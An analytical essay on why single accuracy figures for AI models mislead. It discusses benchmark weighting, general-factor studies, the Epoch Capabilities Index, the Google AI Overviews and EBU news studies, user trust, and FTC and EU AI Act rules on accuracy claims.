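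Without dominance, the ranking can still hold under moderate changes in the mix of queries. If a fraction d of queries moves between categories, the overall lead changes by at most d times the gap between the largest and smallest category leads. The invented model A's lead over model B ranges from +3 points on everyday help to −20 on rare facts, a gap of 23 points. A leads by 2.4 points overall in the chat app, so it stays ahead as long as no more than about a tenth of the queries move (2.4 ÷ 23).

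Finer categories make dominance harder to establish. Suppose a newer model has a 95% chance of beating an older one in each category, independently. It then has about a 60% chance of winning all of 10 categories, but only about an 8% chance of winning all of 50. Real leads aren't independent across categories, and a model several generations newer may well dominate. But a buyer needs to know whether one of two current models dominates the other.

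### Do scores rise together?

The best early evidence for stable rankings came from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images similar to their training data with their accuracy on different images, such as new variants of a standard test, satellite photographs and wildlife pictures. The two were strongly correlated across many types of model, so a tester could often predict which model would do better on the new images. The correlation was weaker for some artificially distorted pictures and for tissue samples. All of these models were built for narrow tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that answer any request.

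Researchers have looked for a *general factor* in language models' benchmark scores. Charles Spearman introduced this idea in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for this factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescale the columns to have the same spread, and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If this sum accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model nearly reproduces the table.

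Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for human tests. The share was lower in studies of other models and benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors passing its statistical test.

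These percentages are less reassuring for someone choosing between two models. With five benchmarks, a factor that explains 90% of the variation implies an average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks. If scores follow bell curves, two randomly chosen models will rank in the same order on two benchmarks about 84% of the time. Part of that agreement comes from newer models beating older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77% and the average correlation to 0.71. At that correlation, two models would switch order between benchmarks about one time in four.

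Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The last figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline. Pooling the models from all periods gave about 93%, but a buyer compares models from the same period, so the single-period figures are more relevant.

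After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the benchmarks were negatively correlated on average (−0.24), which he reads as a sign of specialisation. The average isn't evidence of that, because subtracting a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally makes the remainders add up to about zero, which produces an average correlation near −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53), while school arithmetic and difficult science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). Among models with the same general score, some were better at the first pair and others at the second.

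In other studies, one number did not capture all the differences between models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models on HELM, the benchmark from Liang and colleagues, in which the largest factor, comprehension, explained only 33% of the shared variation. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common factor in the creative work of 83 models, which remained after controlling for differences in reasoning. Two models that reason equally well may therefore differ consistently in creativity.

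### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical procedure then chooses all of these values together to fit the formula

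expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap, and it keeps working after individual benchmarks become too easy.

The index doesn't give a level of accuracy until someone names a benchmark. Epoch AI shows this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty:

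| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's scores can vary widely even within one subject. GPT-5 mini, run at medium effort, has an index of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad test and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. Epoch AI calls an index value "an abstract number" and publishes curves for converting it into benchmark scores.

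The index is easier to defend as a ranking, but its formula assumes much of what such a defence would have to prove. Every slope α is positive, so the formula gives the model with the higher C a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is the dominance condition, with benchmarks in place of categories. If a model is unusually good at programming and poor at mathematics, the fit treats the difference as noise. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which let a reader check for such cases.

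The index's scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These intervals overlap, and neither includes the effect of choosing different benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, reports that Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

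### Models that change places

Current models change rank from one kind of work to another. In the 507 business tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on travel bookings. Among older models, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The paper notes that the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations, so file type may not be the whole cause.

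Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied how such reversals affect an overall ranking. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining voters' rankings can always meet a few reasonable conditions: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result must too, no single voter may dictate the result, and adding a candidate must not change the order of the existing ones.

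HELM's method of ranking models by how often they beat each other violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models are tied for first place. A new model is then added that loses to one of them on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. This breaks the tie, although neither original model has changed.

Average accuracy avoids this problem because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But a tester has to choose weights that set how much a point on one task is worth compared with a point on another. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses another way to avoid it, based on a theorem by Amartya Sen. If the tasks' rankings of the models differ only in limited ways, comparing each pair of models by majority vote across tasks gives a consistent overall ranking. That ranking still depends on which tasks are included.

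To see how much the weights matter for averages, Zhang and Hardt imagined replacing some of the labels in a task's answer key with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the weights that would reorder the models most. The more the models' ranking varied from task to task, the more the overall ranking could change. The correlation was 0.96 when they counted pairs of models that swapped places, and 0.77 when they measured the furthest that any one model moved. They also plotted artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which probably made the correlation look stronger.

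On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tasks, extreme task weights could reverse the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. Even when no task counted more than twice as much as another, 13% of pairs reversed, and one model moved across 45% of the ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, extreme weights reversed only 12% of pairs. A benchmark meant to represent everything people ask has to be diverse, so its ranking will tend to be less stable.

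### A neutral mix from theory

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) tried to define a mix that belongs to no particular user. The paper describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or an exam. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

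The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula has the same form as A(M, P), with environments in place of queries and 2^(−K(μ)) in place of a query's share of the mix.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and the definition favours simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor. Intelligence tests also reward the simple answer. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

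By this measure, IBM's Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it can only play chess. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the measure is a definition rather than a practical test. However, a test could approximate the measure by sampling environments.

The harder problem is that K depends on a *reference machine*, in effect the programming language used to describe environments. An environment with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for programs a million bits long, but even ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents, though it predicts little effect on very capable agents if the machine is simple.

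Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. Suppose that in one environment, a particular first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the winning action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, falls into the bottom group if the winning action is one it wouldn't take first. With a similar construction, Leike and Hutter show that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

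Those machines are contrived, and a more natural one might give sensible results. But researchers haven't found a way to say which machine is natural. One attempt favoured machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, but the calculation had no solution. Limiting the choice to machines that are simple relative to some standard machine leaves the same problem of choosing the standard.

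Dominance doesn't help here either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. A buyer can therefore hope to find dominance only within a limited set of queries.

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, simplicity would be a strange basis for choosing a product. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the simpler ones almost completely determine an agent's score. A pharmacist's questions depend on thousands of facts about particular drugs, and no short program could contain all those facts.

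### Weights from the economy

GDPval chooses its tasks according to the economic value of different kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to a maximum of five. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

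Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts compared a model's result with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

The researchers used wage data to choose the occupations in the test but not to weight them. Each occupation has five tasks in the public set of 220, however much its workers earn in total. The researchers also estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. The most valuable public task is worth $4,114, and all 220 together are worth about $87,700. Weighting tasks by value would raise that one task's share of the total from 0.45% to 4.7%. It would probably lower the models' scores too, because they did worse on longer tasks.

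Someone also has to decide what counts as economic importance. Weighting by total wages counts an hour of a lawyer's time more than an hour of a carer's, while weighting by hours worked would count them equally. Neither includes help with homework or personal advice, which people often ask chatbots for. Someone also had to choose the cut-offs, such as counting an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital.

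GDPval also leaves out much of the work in the occupations it covers. It excludes manual work and tasks that need private personal data, specialised company software or conversations with colleagues. The public tasks cover about 14% of the tasks listed for these occupations in the O*NET database, and almost all come with clear instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, but describes the new set as "not a GDP-weighted sample".

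A tester could fix some of this by weighting the existing results by wages and publishing the weights. The figure would then describe how well a model does paid digital work in one country. That is useful to know, but a hospital in Kenya couldn't tell from it how accurate the model will be on the hospital's own queries.

### Numbers that hold by convention

Other fields use single figures successfully without having found neutral weights. Examples are the SPEC CPU score for processors, the fuel-economy label on American cars and the US consumer price index.

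| | Procedure | Weights | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPEC CPU | Published rules for running and timing a set of programs | Each program counts equally | A new set of programs every several years |
| Fuel-economy label | Standard driving cycles in a laboratory | 55% city and 45% highway, by distance | Major changes to the tests for 2008 models |
| Consumer price index | Regular collection of prices for specified goods and services | Shares of household spending, from a survey | New weights every year since 2023 |

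SPEC divides a reference computer's time on each program by the tested computer's time, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios (multiplying n ratios and taking the nth root). With an ordinary average, the comparison between two computers would depend on the reference. Suppose computer X takes 1 second on one program and 100 on another, while computer Y takes 10 seconds on each. Y would average 5.05 times as fast as X if X were the reference, but X would average 5.05 times as fast as Y if Y were. The geometric mean rates them equal in both cases, so SPEC's comparisons don't depend on its reference computer, though they still depend on its choice of programs.

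The same method fails for accuracy because, unlike running times, the same results can be reported in two ways, as accuracies or as error rates, and these can rank the models differently. Across the three invented categories, model B has the higher geometric mean accuracy (79% to model A's 71%), but A has the lower geometric mean error rate (10.6% to B's 13.4%).

The fuel-economy label works well because it has few categories and their ratings are fairly close. A car that gets 30 miles per gallon in the city and 40 on the highway has a combined rating of about 34, since the calculation averages fuel used per mile. Any driver whose trips resemble the tests will get between 30 and 40. The label also shows the city and highway ratings separately, so someone who drives only on highways can ignore the combined one. Model A's accuracy, by contrast, ranges from 40% to 98% depending on the category.

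The price index covers far more categories, and hardly any household buys exactly the average basket. It works because it has a defined purpose, tracking the cost of what a stated population buys. The statistics office takes the weights from a survey of that population and publishes them with the price changes for individual categories. A pensioner who spends more than average on medicine can at least see how the index differs from her own costs.

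General-purpose models meet some of these conditions. Testers can fix the procedure, as ARC Prize does by labelling its two harnesses, but benchmarks share no common procedure. Epoch AI publishes its code and updates its index regularly. However, its fit gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models clearly and does not account for how often people ask similar questions. OpenAI has published the shares of different query types in ChatGPT, but no one regularly surveys queries across all the major products, as a statistics office does for spending.

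AI benchmarks are also revised differently from price indexes. A statistics office changes its basket of goods when people's spending changes, whereas benchmark builders mostly drop questions that have become easy. If a statistics office dropped products when they became cheap, its index would always make the cost of living look high.

A group of developers and testers could still agree on a standard mix, publish its weights and update them every year. SPEC puts the test suite's year in the name of its score, as in SPEC CPU 2017, so readers know which programs the score covers. A figure called "accuracy on the 2026 consumer mix" would likewise be well defined, because its name would specify P.

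## How do single figures mislead the public?

News reports usually leave out the mix of queries behind an accuracy figure, and readers then apply the figure to their own questions. This happened in 2026 with a test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results.

### The AI Overviews test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The newspaper published the results in April, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986.

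Oumi describes the procedure on its blog. A program typed in each question and saved the overview and the passages it cited. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. GPT-5 compared each answer with SimpleQA's key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the overview against the cited passages.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
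| --- | --- | --- |
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews not fully supported by their sources | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% is the product of the two figures above it (0.85 × 0.63), and the rest are published results. Accuracy rose by 6 points, while the share of overviews that a reader could fully confirm from the cited sources fell by about 15 points. Oumi calls an overview trustworthy if it is both correct and fully supported. By that definition, 61% of the February overviews were untrustworthy, though the title of Oumi's post gives the figure as 50%.

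An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared the overviews only with the passages they linked to, and it acknowledges that Google's system may have used other text. An overview graded correct can also contain a false claim, because GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

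The 91% figure is probably based on fewer than 4,326 overviews. Oumi analysed only overviews whose citations all led to specific passages it could find, and its post doesn't give the number of these.

### From 9% to tens of millions an hour

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The Times reported that the overviews therefore give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. At a 9% error rate, 571 million searches would produce 51 million wrong answers. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and arrived at more than 57 million. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of all searches show an overview, which gives 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

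The calculation needs three numbers:

wrong overviews per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an overview × error rate of those overviews

Multiplying a 9% error rate by all 5 trillion Google searches assumes that every search shows an AI Overview. Ortiz points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that this is not the case. Oumi's test can't supply the share of searches that do show one, because the program kept retrying until an overview appeared. The error rate comes from SimpleQA, so only the number of searches describes what people actually do on Google.

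The result changes a great deal with the two missing numbers. The table gives wrong overviews per hour, in millions:

| Share of searches with an overview | 1% wrong | 9% wrong | 15% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.1 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 25.7 | 42.8 |
| 100% | 5.7 | 51.4 | 85.6 |

At least a million an hour seems hard to avoid. Tens of millions is plausible, but Oumi's test doesn't establish it.

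Google also doesn't choose at random which searches get an overview. Someone who types a bank's name to reach its website hasn't asked a question for an overview to answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found in 2025 that overviews often didn't appear for questions about current news. The error rate in the formula therefore has to come from searches that showed an overview.

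Even a correct count of errors would be a poor guide to an individual user's risk of getting a wrong answer. If Google had twice as many searches, the count would double, but that risk wouldn't change. The count also lacks a comparison. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that the study didn't examine whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, which contain errors too.

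### What Google's objection establishes

Google replied that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

On the wrong answers in SimpleQA's key, Oumi points to SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version with about a quarter of the questions. According to Oumi, each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3 points. A 3-point gap would hardly matter for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but it is a third of a 9% error rate. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 97%.

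Oumi answers the complaint about AI graders with a small manual check. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi, the model that checked sources, made no false-positive judgments and about 3% false-negative ones. Oumi gives no equivalent rates for the model that judged correctness, and it calls that model GPT-5 in one part of its post and GPT-4 in another.

Neither reply addresses the mix of queries, since SimpleQA Verified takes its questions from SimpleQA. Google is right that this mix differs from that of real searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this point was "somewhat valid". SimpleQA's builders kept questions that an AI model had got wrong, which raises the error rate.

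But SimpleQA also leaves out some queries that are hard for a search product. Its answers must not change over time, so it has no questions about this morning's news. In the Times article, a man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the overview that there were no credible reports of his death. SimpleQA's questions are also complete and clearly worded, while real users misremember names and mix up events.

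Suppose overviews are wrong on 2% of easy lookups and 25% of searches that involve recent events or muddled questions. If one search in ten is of the harder kind, the overall error rate is 4.3%. If four in ten are, it is 11.2%, which is higher than the 9% on SimpleQA. Google's objection is a good reason not to apply the 9% to real searches, but it is not a reason to think the true rate is lower unless Google also shows what people search for and how often the overviews answer those searches wrongly.

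Google has the data to settle this. Doing so would require a random sample of real searches that showed an overview, the text each user saw, and people to check the answers. About 7,300 searches would measure a 5% error rate to within half a percentage point. Google would also have to disclose how often each kind of search shows an overview. It has not published comprehensive accuracy data that outsiders have verified, as David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz.

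Outside researchers have no official channel for running large tests on the overviews. Google blocks searches that look automated, so Oumi used browser software that hides the signs of automation. A research group could instead ask volunteers to share their search histories. These would give a much more realistic mix of questions than SimpleQA, though the volunteers may not be typical, and some would probably withhold their medical searches.

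### The 45% figure for news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". In May and June 2025 the broadcasters collected 2,709 answers in 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated them without knowing which assistant had written which.

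The press release, the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the result in its headline as "45% of the time". That is the share of answers with at least one significant problem, and the journalists looked for several kinds. The same answers give very different figures depending on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
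| --- | --- |
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| A significant problem with sources | 31% |
| A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |

The journalists found inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader, or seriously wrong quotations, in one answer in five. But many people who read that assistants "misrepresent" news 45% of the time will conclude that nearly half of the answers were false. The 45% also includes answers with missing or misleading links, which are real faults, especially for broadcasters whose names appear beside claims they never made.

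The 45% also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The study has almost the same number of answers from each assistant, so Gemini's make up about a quarter of the total. If eight in ten answers had come from ChatGPT and the rest equally from the others, the figure would be about 38%. The four assistants were much closer on accuracy alone, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

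The choice of questions matters even more. Excluding problems with sources, the failure rate was 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, with the other questions in between. The researchers chose the 30 questions from popular searches, favouring those that most of the broadcasters had covered. They ignored difficulty, which avoids the bias towards hard questions in most benchmarks, but each question still counts equally, however many people asked it.

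The study covers only news, and the models it tested are now well out of date. The broadcasters began every question by asking the assistants to use their own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have led the assistants to wrongly attribute claims to the broadcasters. But the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their sites, so the assistants had better access than usual.

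The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a more recent study than the one that produced the 45%, a different team tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The test used 2,100 multiple-choice questions that an AI model had written from each day's BBC reports in six languages. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and the average for all six was 88%.

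Someone who saw "45% wrong" in October and "over 90% right" the next year might think that AI had almost stopped getting the news wrong. The models had improved, but the second test was also easier in some ways. Chatbots chose among five options, so they couldn't lose points for a misleading account of a trade war or a bad link. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points.

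The 88% also hides two weaknesses. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other five languages, mainly because the chatbots found English pages with different details instead of the Hindi report. Hindi made up a sixth of the questions, so it lowered the overall figure by less than 2 points. When the researchers added small false assumptions to questions from the US and Canada, four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions fell to between 19% and 70%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, warns that a single accuracy figure largely hides such differences.

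### Do people act on a stated accuracy?

People form beliefs about AI accuracy whether or not anyone publishes a figure. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information.

Experiments suggest that a published accuracy figure affects users' behaviour, but so does the performance they see for themselves. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates, then showed them a model's prediction and let them change their answer. People's trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy and how well it did in front of them, and the effect of the stated figure varied with what they observed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) cites several studies in which people lost trust in a system, and sometimes stopped using it,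 after it made mistakes or did worse than they expected.

Experience doesn't reliably correct a misleading figure, though. If 9% of answers are wrong, someone who carefully checks ten of them still has a 39% chance of finding no error. Most people check far fewer. Chandler reports 2025 figures from the Pew Research Center showing that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked one of its links in only 1% of visits. Users also see only how a model handles the kinds of questions they ask. Someone who has asked the invented model A for help with fifty emails has seen it work almost every time, and has learned nothing about its 40% accuracy on rare facts.

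*Adjust for Trust* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A single accuracy figure can cause both in the same person. A user who hears that a model is 91% accurate may trust it too much on obscure dates and too little on spelling.

Explaining the figure better doesn't necessarily help. In a 2023 experiment with 281 people, Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and Ujwal Gadiraju used analogies to explain the stated accuracy of a system that predicted whether loan applicants would repay. The analogies didn't make participants better at judging when to follow the system.

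Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people were much better at working out what a positive medical test means when the information came as counts of people instead of percentages. Those problems require combining several numbers, such as how common a disease is and how often the test misses it. "9 in 100 answers are wrong" may be easier to picture than "91% accurate", but there are no other numbers to combine, so the benefit could be much smaller. Readers also need to know which questions the model was asked, and a count can leave that out as easily as a percentage can.

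The wording of an answer may affect people's trust more than any published figure. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap's group in which people saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an AI's response. Nearly 90% trusted the response when those words expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when they expressed doubt. If models sounded doubtful mainly when they were wrong, their wording would warn people about individual answers. But wrong answers can also sound certain. In 2025, the EBU found that Gemini, asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, said in one answer that they hadn't been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film.

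### What a user needs to know

Before relying on an answer, a user needs to know how often the model is wrong on similar questions, and whether that is often enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and always catches a mistake, while an uncaught mistake wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%.

In the invented chat app, model A is wrong on 4.6% of queries overall. A user who knows only that will never check, because checking everything would take 100 minutes per 100 queries, and mistakes lose the user only 92. The figures by category lead to a better decision. Model A is wrong on 2% of everyday requests, 10% of current facts and 60% of rare facts, so the user should check only the two kinds of fact. That takes 20 minutes per 100 queries and leaves 32 minutes of losses, for a total of 52.

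A usage-weighted figure suits the company behind the app, but for an individual user, reporting by category is the most useful of the three methods, provided people can recognise the categories when they type a question. Most people can recognise a question about this morning's news or a medicine, but few could say which of 18 cognitive scales their question places high demands on. If the user can't tell which category a question belongs to, and a mistake would be serious, the worst-category figure is the safer guide.

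None of these figures shows how hard an answer is to check. If an overview's links don't support what it says, the user has to search again, and checking might take four minutes instead of one. Checking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 20%, so it would be reasonable for the user to stop checking answers about current facts and accept that one in ten is wrong.

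## What do regulators ask for, and what should they ask for?

US regulators have used rules against deceptive advertising to challenge accuracy figures. From December 2027, the European Union will go further and require companies to declare an accuracy level for some AI products. Neither approach requires a developer to state how accurate a general-purpose model is.

### Two advertised figures

Workado sold an online tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of AI-generated text, but the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy, and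 on non-academic text written by AI, the tool was correct about 53% of the time.

If the tool really was 98% accurate on academic writing, a customer whose texts were one-tenth academic would have seen an accuracy of 57.5%, and only a customer who submitted nothing but academic writing would have seen 98%. The FTC asked whether the advertised figure held for the tool's intended purpose, which it judged by what customers submitted, so it didn't need to settle which figure was the tool's true accuracy.

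The 53% figure is also ambiguous. The FTC's analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, while the FTC press release describes it as accuracy on "general-purpose content" and quotes an official who compared the tool to a coin toss. If the test contained only AI-generated text, a tool that labelled everything as AI would have scored 100%. Such a test also couldn't show how often the tool wrongly labelled human writing as AI, which is what a student or a freelance journalist would most want to know.

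The FTC later approved a final order 3–0. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims aren't misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. The proposed version also gave Workado one day after making a claim to post a description of its evidence on its website.

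In its published accounts of the order, the FTC doesn't prescribe a test or a mix of queries. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says regulators will probably want information about how a company trained and tested its model, but that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

The other case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were using it, and the company advertised an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Investigators found that its figures were "likely inaccurate". In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully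 and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them. Pieces objected that the press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

As the attorney general quotes it, the advertised rate has no unit in its denominator, so it could be per 100,000 claims or per 100,000 summaries. If a summary contains 20 claims, one severe error per 100,000 claims could mean one in every 5,000 summaries. A rate of one per 100,000 summaries would also be very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule from the section on worst cases, Pieces would have needed to check 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. A clinician who took five minutes over each would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A regulator can therefore doubt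 such a rate without testing the product, by asking how many summaries people checked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Cases like these depend on a company having made a claim. The EU AI Act instead requires companies to publish an accuracy figure for systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools for screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must declare the level and the metrics. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

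The Act ties these duties to a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. A tester can work out from this which queries to collect for a high-risk system, roughly as the sorting office made clear for the postcode reader. The definition also covers promotional material, so a provider who tests a tool on simple cases and writes a narrow purpose into the manual can't advertise it for everything without widening the purpose that the accuracy figure has to cover.

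A tool's intended purpose narrows the mix of queries it will receive but doesn't fully determine it. Suppose a tool checks whether job applicants meet an employer's stated requirements, and is right for 95% of applicants with domestic qualifications and 75% of those with foreign ones. Two employers could both use it for its intended purpose, yet its accuracy would be 94% for the first, with 5% foreign-qualified applicants, and 85% for the second, with 50%. The second employer would know what to expect only if the provider reported accuracy for each group, or at least warned that the tool is less accurate on foreign qualifications.

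Much of the information needed to interpret the figure goes into technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public usually can't see. This documentation must describe the test data, metrics and testing procedure, and include dated and signed test reports. A buyer who gets only the instructions may therefore see a level of accuracy without learning which queries produced it.

A general-purpose model doesn't have a single intended purpose, and the accuracy duties don't apply to it as such. Its developer must instead document things like how it was trained and what tasks it is meant for, and pass some of this information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for serious risks and document the methods and results. They can do this without measuring how often the model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. The EU's voluntary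 code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form that covers things like model size, training data and energy use, but not accuracy.

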